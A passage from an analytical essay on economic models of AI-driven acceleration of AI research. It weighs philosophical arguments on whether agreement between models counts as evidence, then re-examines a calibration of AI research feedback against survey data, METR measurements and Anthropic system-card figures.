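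In every model, the researchers varied population growth, productivity growth and how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Running the larger models thousands of times would have been too slow, so each modelling team ran its model for a grid of values, and the researchers fitted a simple formula to each model's results. They then drew random parameter values from the same probability distributions for every model and put them into these formulas. The study covered results up to 2100, such as temperature, output and the damage from emissions, assuming very little new climate policy.

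Gillingham and colleagues found that uncertainty about the three parameters mattered more than the differences between the models. In most cases productivity growth had a much larger influence than population or the climate's response. They concluded that climate economists should pay more attention to parameters than they usually do.

The balance depends on which parameters vary. An earlier US government study of three models found substantial differences between them, but the climate's response was the only parameter it varied in all three. Gillingham and colleagues caution that they cover uncertainty about structure only "to a limited extent". Their six models came from established teams that were able to take part, and an assumption shared by all six would not show up as a difference between them.

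The finding is unlikely to carry over to AI, mainly because productivity growth plays a different role there. In the climate study, it is a number that the researchers supply, and it affects the results more than any other input. A model of AI automation is supposed to explain productivity growth. A disagreement over whether AI speeds up research would therefore appear in the climate study as two values of one parameter, but in AI economics it appears as two different model structures.

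The type of conclusion matters as well. Suppose two economic models of AI are equally credible. One is the three-factor example from the section on sensitivity analysis, in which growth accelerates in 94% of runs. The other has no feedback loop, so growth never accelerates. If we take equal numbers of runs from each, the choice of model accounts for about 89% of the variance in whether growth accelerates, and the parameters account for the other 11%.

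The method could still be useful if several teams tested their economic models of AI with the same ranges for the return to research and the strength of bottlenecks, then compared the results. But this works only for parameters that every model contains. Acemoglu's formula has no return to research, so someone would first have to add a research loop to it.

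## Whether agreement between models counts as evidence

If several teams made such a comparison and growth accelerated in every model, the result would be what philosophers of science call derivationally robust, meaning that it follows from several different sets of assumptions. They disagree about whether that would be evidence about the real economy. The debate began in biology, where researchers also work with equations they know to be wrong.

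### Independent lies

The ecologist Richard Levins studied how several species evolve together in a changing environment. A faithful model of this might need 100 equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Biologists therefore use simpler models, but then they can't always tell whether a result comes from the biology or from a simplification.

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, suggested studying a problem with several models that simplify it differently but share a biological assumption. If the models give similar results, those results probably don't depend on the details of any one model.

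His main example is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wider range of conditions. Three of his models support this claim: one has two habitats, another has a continuous range of environments, and a third adds simple genetics.

Levins also gave an example of misleading agreement. Two models imply that a species that breeds faster has a smaller average population. One describes a single species with a maximum population, and the other describes many predators and prey with no maximum. But in both, a higher breeding rate also makes an oversized population crash faster, which nobody had intended. Levins pointed out that adding predators to the single-species model can reverse the result. The population then settles at:

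population = K × (1 − p/r)

Here K is the maximum population, p is the rate at which predators kill the animals and r is the breeding rate. If K is 1,000 and p is 10% a year, raising r from 20% to 50% increases the population from 500 to 800.

The philosopher William Wimsatt compared agreement between models to measuring one thing in several independent ways. *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) gives the usual example of Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Very different experiments gave the same value, which would have been very unlikely if molecules didn't exist.

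The strength of this argument depends on whether the methods make independent errors. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and each of three methods judges such claims correctly 70% of the time. If all three support the claim and their errors are independent, its probability rises to 93%. If they always make the same errors, the second and third results add no evidence, and the probability rises only to 70%.

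### Orzack and Sober's three cases

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, Orzack and Sober (1993) argue that the value of agreement depends on what people already know about the models:

- **One of the models is true, but nobody knows which.** A result that follows from all of them must then be true.
- **All of the models are false.** A false model can have false consequences, and so can ten of them, so the agreement doesn't show that the result is true.
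- **Nobody knows whether any of the models is true.** The agreement may again come from something the models share and not from the world.

Orzack and Sober accept that agreement proves the result in the first case, but they consider that case unusual. Economic models of AI belong to the second. GATE, for example, assumes that an all-knowing planner divides up the world's output, which nobody believes will happen.

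Orzack and Sober point out that false models can agree. For example, every biological model in which natural selection is the only force implies an infinite population. Similarly, every growth model with a constant F above 1 implies infinite output at a finite date, and adding more such models wouldn't make infinite output more believable.

They also argue that using data to choose between competing models doesn't test a result that all the models share. Suppose two growth models fit the past equally well and both imply that automation raises growth. New data might favour one model over the other, but either model would still imply that automation raises growth, so that claim would need a separate test.

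### Weisberg's common structure

The philosopher Michael Weisberg treats agreement between models as a way to find a conditional claim. A modeller first checks that several models give the same result, then looks for a structure they share. The result and the structure are combined into a "robust theorem", which says that, other things being equal, the result follows if the structure is present. The modeller also checks whether this connection holds for different parameter values.

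A standard example is the Volterra principle, which concerns a poison that kills predators and prey at the same rate. In the simplest model, prey multiply at a rate α and predators die off at a rate γ. Each predator reduces the growth rate of prey by β, and each prey animal raises the growth rate of predators by δ. The average numbers are then:

prey = γ/δ

predators = α/β

A poison that kills both species at a rate ε raises γ by ε and lowers α by ε, so prey become more common and predators rarer. If α and γ are 0.5 and β and δ are 0.01, there are on average 50 prey and 50 predators. With ε at 0.1, the averages become 60 prey and 40 predators.

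Later modellers derived the same principle using different equations for how predators hunt, models that give prey places to hide, and simulations of individual animals. In all these models, prey feed the growth of predators and predators hold back the growth of prey. To apply the principle to a particular sea, a biologist still has to find out whether the fish there affect each other in this way.

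Applying Weisberg's method to AI requires some care in choosing the structure. If the structure is "F is above 1" and the result is "growth accelerates", the connection follows from the definition of F. One derivation proves it, so a second model that gives the same result adds no further evidence for the connection.

A more informative structure to choose is the assumption that machines can do every task in production, including making more machines. Growth rises in all four of Trammell and Korinek's cases that have this structure, so the robust theorem is that growth rises if machines can do all of production.

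### Substantial assumptions and convenient ones

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni reply to Orzack and Sober that a false model can have true parts. They divide a model's assumptions into three kinds:

- Substantial assumptions describe the mechanism that the modeller thinks is at work. The modeller hopes they are roughly true.
- Galilean assumptions set aside other influences that the modeller knows or suspects are real.
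- Tractability assumptions make the mathematics manageable. They are usually false, and the modeller hopes this doesn't matter.

If a result survives when modellers replace one false assumption made for convenience with a different one, it is less likely to come from either. It could still come from the assumptions that all the models share, but someone who already finds the substantial assumptions credible has more reason to believe it. Kuorikoski and colleagues don't claim that such agreement replaces data, and they accept that it is worthless if the substantial assumptions have no empirical support.

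Their case study is Paul Krugman's model of why industry clusters in one region. Krugman assumed that a fixed fraction of each shipment melts in transit, like an iceberg, so he didn't have to model a transport industry. He also used a constant-elasticity formula for consumer preferences. Other economists replaced both assumptions with different unrealistic ones, and industry in the new models still clustered when transport was cheap, firms had strong market power and large-scale production was much more efficient than small-scale production.

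However, the result changed when economists made farm goods costly to transport in the model. Industry could then stay spread out even if manufactured goods were cheap to ship. In Kuorikoski and colleagues' view, the new model identified another real influence by dropping a Galilean assumption, so they don't treat the change as a failure of Krugman's mechanism. Similarly, in Trammell and Korinek's survey, scarce land turns accelerating growth into steady growth by opposing the original feedback, which still operates.

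The main assumptions in economic models of AI can be sorted in the same way:

| Assumption | Kind | How much the models vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Better technology or higher output speeds up further improvement | Substantial | Models that produce acceleration share it, but they include different loops |
| Machines can eventually do every task, or all but a vanishing share | Substantial | Most models share it, though Jones and Tonetti also try a future in which people always do 3% |
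| Regulation and public opposition don't slow automation | Galilean | Most models share it |
| A single number measures the technology of each sector or field | Tractability | Nearly all models share it |
| Research returns follow a power law, so 1% more effort always has the same percentage effect | Tractability | Most models share it, but Trammell adds a limit on how many researchers can work at once |
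| Tasks combine with a constant elasticity | Tractability | Models use different values of ρ but usually keep the formula |
| A rule decides how much the economy invests | Tractability | GATE uses a planner, while Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate growth from a given saving rate |

Agreement between the models is most useful for checking whether a result depends on the investment rule. A planner invests far more than real investors do, while a given saving rate doesn't respond to incentives. These errors are very different, so a rise in growth that appears under both rules probably doesn't come from either error.

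Agreement is much less useful for the constant-elasticity formula. GATE, Tadepalli's model and Jones and Tonetti's model all imply that output has a ceiling if automation stops partway, and all three use this formula with a negative ρ. To see how much the formula matters, take the two-task economy from the section on bottlenecks, with ρ at −0.65. Suppose that 99% of output follows the usual formula and 1% is a simple average of the work done on the two tasks:

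| Increase in work on one task | Output with the usual formula | Output with the mixed formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 10,000-fold | 2.9 | 53 |
| Without limit | 2.9 | Unlimited |

Only one of the two formulas has a ceiling, but they would be hard to tell apart in data from an economy where work on the automated task had risen only 100-fold. The mixed formula is invented and may be unrealistic, but testing any range of negative values for ρ would not reveal that the ceiling depends on the choice of formula. Shared assumptions can therefore undermine sceptical conclusions as well as optimistic ones.

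### Can models be independent?

The philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova criticised this defence in 2011. They argued that modellers never replace all of a model's false assumptions, so they can't rule out that one of the remaining ones produces the result. They also argued that the models are rarely independent. Economists choose assumptions from a standard set, often because they give the expected result, so the models may agree only because they share assumptions. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova see comparing models as a way to discover hypotheses, which researchers then have to test in other ways.

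One of their examples comes from auction theory. Several kinds of auction bring the seller the same average revenue, and this result holds under many changes to the model. But it fails if one bidder's information about the item's value is related to another's, as it often is in real auctions.

In their reply, *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) point out that every model contains false assumptions. If one false assumption were enough to disqualify a model, scientists couldn't use models to represent causes at all. Kuorikoski et al. accept the auction example but think it shows that the result depends on an assumption known to be false, which is the kind of dependence that comparing models is supposed to reveal.

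They count two convenient assumptions as independent as long as modellers have no reason to expect both to cause the same error. They also rely on competition between researchers. One economist may use a narrow set of methods and have a favourite result, but rivals gain by showing that the result is fragile.

Competition of this kind exists in the economics of AI, but the field is small and some papers share authors. Tom Davidson co-wrote Forethought's simulation of software progress, its argument about the return to research, and the model in which progress spreads between sectors. Whitfill and Wu estimated how far researchers can replace chips and also worked on the model by Cunningham and colleagues. Agreement among these papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of papers by unconnected teams. However, Trammell questioned the shared assumption that research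 speeds up without limit as researchers are added, and showed that changing it can stop the acceleration.

Kuorikoski and colleagues partly concede the objection about toolboxes. They write that if a whole field never questions its core assumptions, no amount of comparing models will bring it closer to finding real causes. Wimsatt thought this had happened in biology. In many evolutionary models, selection between groups had no effect, but he argued that this result came from a bias the models shared.

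Simulating individual animals was a good test of the Volterra principle because it replaced nearly all the convenient assumptions at once. A comparable test for AI would simulate individual firms and laboratories that make their own decisions, instead of using one equation for all research. If growth still accelerated in that simulation, it would be much harder to attribute the acceleration to the power law or the constant elasticity.

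### What one more derivation adds

Jonah Schupbach argues that agreement is valuable as evidence to the extent that it rules out rival explanations. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny grains from pollen moving in water. He ruled out currents and evaporation as causes, and when he later saw the same motion in powdered minerals, he could also rule out that the grains moved because they were alive. Looking at more pollen of the same kind would not have ruled out any further explanations.

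For models, a rival explanation is that some particular assumption produces the result. GATE's planner knows exactly when automation will happen, but growth still accelerated when Potlogea and Ho made the planner uncertain, which counts against the explanation that foresight causes the surge. Changing ρ from −0.65 to −0.70 would rule out hardly any rival explanations, because few people suspect that the acceleration depends on such a small difference.

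In a forthcoming paper, *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen objects to a step in Schupbach's mathematical argument. Schupbach assumes that if the favoured explanation is right, the next derivation is almost certain to succeed. But modellers could be that certain only if they already thought the changed assumption was irrelevant, and then there would be little to learn. Lehtinen replaces this step with two rules about which assumptions a result needs:

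- If a modeller derives a result from a new combination of assumptions, confidence that the result depends on each of them should rise.
- If a modeller derives the result without an assumption that earlier derivations used, that assumption isn't necessary for the result.

The rules work only if there was real doubt about whether the discarded assumption was needed, and if no single assumption is already known to imply the result by itself. More models can't strengthen the link between F above 1 and acceleration, because F above 1 is already known to imply acceleration by itself.

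Automation raises growth in both GATE and Erdil and Besiroglu's model. In GATE, this result follows from reinvestment in AI, a planner and automation that reaches 100%. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume reinvestment and full automation, but use a given saving rate instead of a planner. Under Lehtinen's rules, the planner is therefore unnecessary, and we should be more confident that the result depends on reinvestment and full automation.

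McLoone, Orzack and Sober raised a more basic objection in 2025. Whether a result follows from a set of assumptions is a matter of logic, so a perfect reasoner would already know the answer and would learn nothing from a new derivation. Lehtinen agrees, but replies that real modellers aren't perfect reasoners. Nobody could tell just by reading GATE's equations how growth would respond to an uncertain planner.

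Lehtinen calls the resulting gain in confidence non-empirical, because it concerns the link between assumptions and result and involves no new data. The gain can also be small. According to *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a result could be false because every model in a family shares a false component, so high confidence requires showing that the result doesn't depend on any of the false assumptions.

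### What agreement can establish about AI

Agreement can strengthen the claim that acceleration follows from a mechanism, but it can't show that the mechanism exists. The effect on an overall forecast is easy to calculate. Let the mechanism be AI that does all AI research, with each improvement in algorithms allowing more AI researchers to run. Ignoring other causes of acceleration:

chance of acceleration = chance that the mechanism is present × chance of acceleration if it is present

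Suppose someone puts these chances at 40% and 70%, which makes the chance of acceleration 28%. If new models with very different assumptions raise the 70% to 95%, the chance of acceleration rises to 38%. No amount of agreement between models can raise it above 40%, because only evidence about the world can change the 40%.

The second number is also still in dispute. This mechanism doesn't lead to acceleration if coordination limits research too severely, as in some versions of Trammell's model, or if a fixed supply of chips limits it too severely, as in one of Whitfill and Wu's models.

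Researchers would get direct evidence by measuring, as Burtsev calls for, how much each generation of AI speeds up the work and how much harder the work gets while the number of chips is fixed. They would also need to know which tasks still require people.

A forecast that can't yet be checked gains indirect evidence from a checkable result that depends on the same mechanism. Lehtinen's example is climate models, which forecast the temperature in 2100 and also produce the warming of the past century, which thermometers have recorded. If both results depend on the effect of greenhouse gases and not on, say, a particular way of modelling clouds, past temperatures support the forecast. When climate scientists run the models without the increase in carbon dioxide, the models typically fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1°C, which is evidence that the result depends on carbon dioxide.

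An equivalent test for AI would be to model recent software progress with and without AI's contribution to research. At present, the difference would probably be too small to detect. If AI had raised research effort by 20%, and 1% more effort speeds up discovery by 0.5%, progress would be about 10% faster. Software efficiency would then double every 7.3 months instead of every 8, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in the earlier estimate of 8 months. The test would become useful if AI multiplied research effort several times over.

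When models share assumptions, evidence against one can also count against another. *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness* (Lehtinen 2016) discusses climate models that matched past temperatures but underestimated how fast Arctic summer sea ice melts. This failure weakens the temperature forecast only if the forecast also depends on the faulty part of the model.

GATE's failed prediction of investment in 2025 may also count against other models, depending on which assumption caused the failure. If it was the assumption of a planner, the failure does little to weaken the case for faster growth, because Erdil and Besiroglu get that result without a planner. If it was the assumption that software can replace workers without robots or other equipment, the failure counts against every model whose forecast of rapid automation depends on that assumption.

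The history of world population supports the claim that feedback between people and ideas can accelerate growth for centuries. But humans produced those ideas, so this history provides little evidence about whether AI can replace human researchers.

Whether automation can be completed is even harder to test indirectly, because Jones and Tonetti's growth paths look the same for 75 years either way. Researchers would have to study the tasks themselves, for example by listing what people still do in AI laboratories and recording which of those tasks each new generation of AI automates.

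## How to decide which conclusions are supported

Recording which tasks people still do in AI laboratories would take years. Until then, readers have to judge a model's conclusions by its equations, its inputs and the few measurements available. The checks work best in this order:

1. State the claim in full, including its conditions, its period and what is supposed to grow.
2. Find the inequality that makes the claim true or false.
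3. Confirm that some credible inputs would make the claim false, since otherwise varying them adds no evidence.
4. Vary the inputs to the inequality together, over ranges that have evidence behind them, and look for combinations that couldn't occur together.
5. Calculate how far the inputs are from the values at which the claim fails.
6. Change the equations, for example by adding a feedback loop that the model leaves out.
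7. Compare the result with measurements that the modeller didn't use.
8. Write down the strongest claim that survives.

Writing the full claim down first makes it easy to see how much of it is left at the end.

The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues is a good test case because its result depends on three rough numbers. In the version of 15 September 2026, they conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", though the loops appear to be strengthening.

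### The claim and its inequality

The claim is about algorithmic efficiency, with the numbers of human researchers and chips held fixed. Extending it to AI capability requires the superelasticity term described earlier. Cunningham and colleagues guess that this term is close to zero, because capability has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of computing power over many orders of magnitude.

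The period is less clear. The word "currently" suggests the present, but the most important input is an average over the period from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) to Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026). Cunningham and colleagues call this the last two years of progress, although the models were released only about 15 months apart.

The inequality is the three-factor condition derived earlier. Feedback is self-sustaining if:

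return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many AI benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues fill in the three factors as follows:

- **Return to research: 1.** Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio of their growth rates is ln 3/ln 3.
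- **Index points per unit of algorithmic progress: 6.5.** A 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points, and a doubling adds 4.5. The figure comes from the relationship between the index and training compute, on the assumption that better algorithms help as much as more computing power.
- **Gain in research effort per index point: about 9%.** When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold uplift, meaning that AI made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet, and ln 4/16 is 0.087.

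With the first two values, each point would have to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Multiplying the three factors gives 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, well below the threshold of 1. Cunningham and colleagues publish the 15% and the 9%, but the 0.56 and the variations on it below are new calculations that use their formula with figures from their tables and other sources.

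The product could be above or below 1, so varying the inputs can test this claim.

### Varying progress and uplift together

The paper's tables include three estimates of yearly algorithmic progress. One is threefold for pretraining, the main stage of training. The others cover everything that goes into making a model and put progress at 3.5-fold and tenfold. If research effort triples each year, the products are:

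| Uplift over 16 points | Progress of 3× a year | Progress of 3.5× a year | Progress of 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Threefold | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| Fourfold | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.18 |

Only the combination of tenfold progress and a fourfold uplift reverses the verdict, so the question is whether that combination is credible.

The fourfold uplift is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues call it very likely an overestimate and note that staff are only one input to research. If staff account for half of research effort and become four times as productive, total effort only doubles (the square root of 4 is 2), as in the top row of the table. They also cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. With that share, effort rises 1.6-fold. The product is then 0.19 with threefold progress and 0.39 with tenfold progress.

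The 16 points and the fourfold uplift also come from different models. Staff reported the uplift for Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the points are for Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, that model did not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. If Mythos Preview scored 20 points more than 3.7 Sonnet, for example, the original product would fall from 0.56 to 0.45.

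The investment firm Paradigm's *RSI Simulator* includes an explorer for trying other values in the paper's models. An accompanying game uses parameters chosen for teaching, so its results aren't forecasts.

### Whether the inputs belong together

The return to research compares algorithmic progress with the research effort behind it, so both have to cover the same work. The threefold estimate covers only pretraining, while the effort figures cover whole companies, so it may make the return look too low. The 3.5-fold and tenfold estimates have a more suitable scope, but they are far apart even though they are meant to measure the same thing.

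Growth in research effort is an average of the growth in each input, weighted by its share of spending. Staff numbers have grown two- to threefold a year, and the total supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If staff numbers double each year and account for a third of spending, and computing power for experiments accounts for the rest and grows as fast as the chip supply, effort grows 2.8-fold a year. Threefold is therefore a reasonable estimate for the years before AI did much of the research.

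It may be too low for 2026. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July statement from OpenAI that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. With tenfold progress and a fourfold uplift, the product exceeds 1 only if research effort grew less than 3.7-fold a year.

The uplift from AI adds to the growth in research effort. If AI multiplied research effort by four in 15 months, effort would have grown roughly threefold a year from AI alone. With another threefold from people and chips, it would have grown about ninefold a year. If algorithms improved tenfold a year over the same period, the return to research would be ln 10/ln 9, or about 1, and the product would fall from 1.18 to 0.59.

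The 1.18 figure could still be right if the tenfold progress happened before most of the uplift. The return could also be higher than calculated here if progress was speeding up, because the calculation assumes steady progress.

A second problem concerns the index. At 6.5 points per unit, tenfold yearly progress in algorithms would alone add 15 points a year. But from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8, algorithms and computing power together added only about 13 points a year. So the 6.5-point figure and the tenfold rate can't both be right for these models, unless each new model was trained with less computing power than the last.

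If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, in line with the long-run trend, and algorithms improved tenfold, matching the actual gain in the index would require about 3.4 points per unit of progress instead of 6.5. The product would then be 0.61, even with a fourfold uplift.

The 1.18 therefore depends on combining a high estimate of progress, an effort estimate from an earlier period, and a value of 6.5 that doesn't fit the recent index scores. It is weak evidence that feedback is self-sustaining, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on data that companies haven't published.

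### How far the verdict is from reversing

The product has to rise by 78% to reach 1. If only one input is wrong, these are the break-even values:

| Input | Value in the calibration | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly algorithmic progress | 3-fold | 7-fold |
| Yearly growth in research effort | 3-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Index points per unit of algorithmic progress | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| Uplift over 16 points | 4-fold | 11.7-fold |
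| Points over which a fourfold uplift occurred | 16 | 9 |

Smaller errors can also reverse the conclusion if they occur together. It reverses if all three factors in the inequality are 21% too low, meaning that the return should be 1.21, the gain per point 10.5% and the third factor 7.9. None of the three is estimated precisely enough to rule out an error of that size.

Whether the word "currently" is justified depends most on the last row of the table. The 9% is an average over 16 points, but self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much the next point adds. If AI made researchers a third more productive over the first eight points, then tripled their productivity over the next eight, the total uplift would still be fourfold and the average product 0.56, but the product for the last eight points would be 0.89. If the whole uplift came within the last nine points, the feedback would already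 be at the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of increase, so if the reported uplift is accurate, the average probably understates the feedback at the end of the period. Exaggerated self-reports would inflate the average, and nobody knows which error is larger.

### Adding the loops that the calibration leaves out

Cunningham and colleagues leave the funding loop out of the calibration. But AI companies already spend revenue on chips, so it's worth checking how strong the loop would have to be to change the results.

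The core loop contributes 0.56, which leaves a gap of 0.44. In the training channel, more capable AI brings in more money for training chips. For this channel alone to close the gap, with the elasticity of 6.5, each index point would have to raise spending on these chips by about 6.7%.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown around threefold a year. At 13 index points a year, that is about 8.6% per index point. If better AI caused all of this growth, and spending on chips rose in proportion, the training channel would contribute another 0.56. That would bring the total to 1.12 and reverse the conclusion. The conclusion would reverse as long as better AI caused at least 78% of the revenue growth.

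These assumptions are generous because revenue also grows as more customers discover existing products, and outside investment funds much of AI companies' spending. Building data centres also takes time, and heavy demand could push up the price of chips. But the calculation leaves out the extra chips that companies would buy for research. The "not self-sustaining" conclusion for a fixed stock of chips therefore can't be extended to a company that keeps buying more.

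An appendix to the paper adds another loop, in which better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run AI, so the same chips can support more AI researchers. This loop could also help close the gap, but there is no estimate of its strength. METR's NanoGPT test, described earlier, suggests that the loop is currently weak, although The Decoder reports that the agents started from a version that people had already heavily optimised.

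Other changes to the model's structure make the conclusion better supported. If algorithms raise capability only half as much as computing power does, as in the earlier example, the product falls from 0.56 to 0.28. A limit on how many AI researchers can usefully work at once would also lower the product.

### Measurements of AI's effect on research

Direct measurements can test the weakest input, the gain in research effort. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders. The median reported speedup from AI was 3 times, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

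Answers about time saved and value added differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use it to build an interactive display of her data in an hour, when she would otherwise not have built one at all. She has saved a lot of time on that task but added little to the project. Value added is therefore a better measure for the calibration than time saved.

Respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. If the index rose 13 points a year, research effort would have risen by about 3.4% per index point, and the product would be 0.22. Even with tenfold algorithmic progress, the product would be only 0.46.

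However, few respondents worked at leading AI companies, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Self-reports can also be badly wrong. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers overestimated AI's effect on their task times by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains in the survey.

Dubach reports that a follow-up experiment covered 57 developers, and that those from the original study finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. But some developers avoided tasks they would have had to do without AI. METR (2026) considers the central estimate "likely a bad proxy" for the real effect.

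Spending data provide a check that doesn't rely on people's impressions of their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates which imply that one index point is equivalent to having 15–30% more AI researchers. The gain in total research effort is this percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Reaching the 15% threshold would require a share of 51% under the higher estimate, and even 100% wouldn't be enough under the lower one. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the required shares fall to 24% and 49%, respectively. These estimates rely on work from 2023, and companies don't publish the actual share.

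### What a doubling of the pace would mean

Companies can also measure the pace of AI progress itself. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in development. Anthropic added that the model was far from being able to replace its research scientists and engineers, and that external testing supported this assessment. One outside tester, METR (2026), had ten business days to test the model and used five tasks. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit.

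METR had much more access for its next study, published on 5 November. Its researchers examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty.

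The two findings may be compatible. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is below 2. But METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has probably crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The blogger thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and treats the report as a sign that fully automated AI research may be less than a year away.

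A doubling of the pace doesn't by itself imply that feedback is above the threshold. Suppose the numbers of researchers and chips keep growing at their usual rates, and something raises the growth of the index by one point a year. In the calibration, research effort then grows 8.7 percentage points faster, and so do algorithms. This adds 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56 points a year to the growth of the index. Each further addition is 0.56 times the last, so the pace settles at:

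new pace = pace without feedback / (1 − product)

A product of 0.56 eventually makes progress 2.3 times as fast, without self-sustaining acceleration. METR's estimate of 1.9 times would correspond to a product of 0.47, and its range of 1.5 to 2.8 would correspond to products from 0.33 to 0.64. The measured acceleration is therefore about what we would expect from feedback below the threshold.

The faster pace could also be the early part of an acceleration that doesn't settle. If the product is above 1, each addition is larger than the last, and the pace passes twice the old rate and keeps rising. One measurement of the pace can't distinguish these cases, but a series could, especially if staff and chips kept growing at a steady rate. The estimate rose from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to 1.9, but METR attributes the difference to its inclusion of newer, unreleased models. thezvi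 notes that with only the released models, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change in the rate of progress.

In the newest informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. With a return to research of 1, that doubling would put the product above 1 if the newer model scored less than 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for a company.

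METR also warns that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine these problems closely because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals as a way to avoid helping others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said it is hard to know by how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

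### The wording that survives

The original conclusion needs three changes. "Currently" has to become a period, because the main input is an average. "Feedback loops" has to become the loop through AI research with a fixed number of chips, because adding the funding loop could reverse the verdict. The conclusion also has to be conditional on the central estimates, because modest errors in several of them could reverse it too. The calibration then supports this claim:

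With the numbers of researchers and chips held fixed, the central estimates imply that AI's average feedback on algorithmic progress between February 2025 and May 2026 was too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. The estimates are too uncertain to rule out stronger feedback, particularly by the end of that period.
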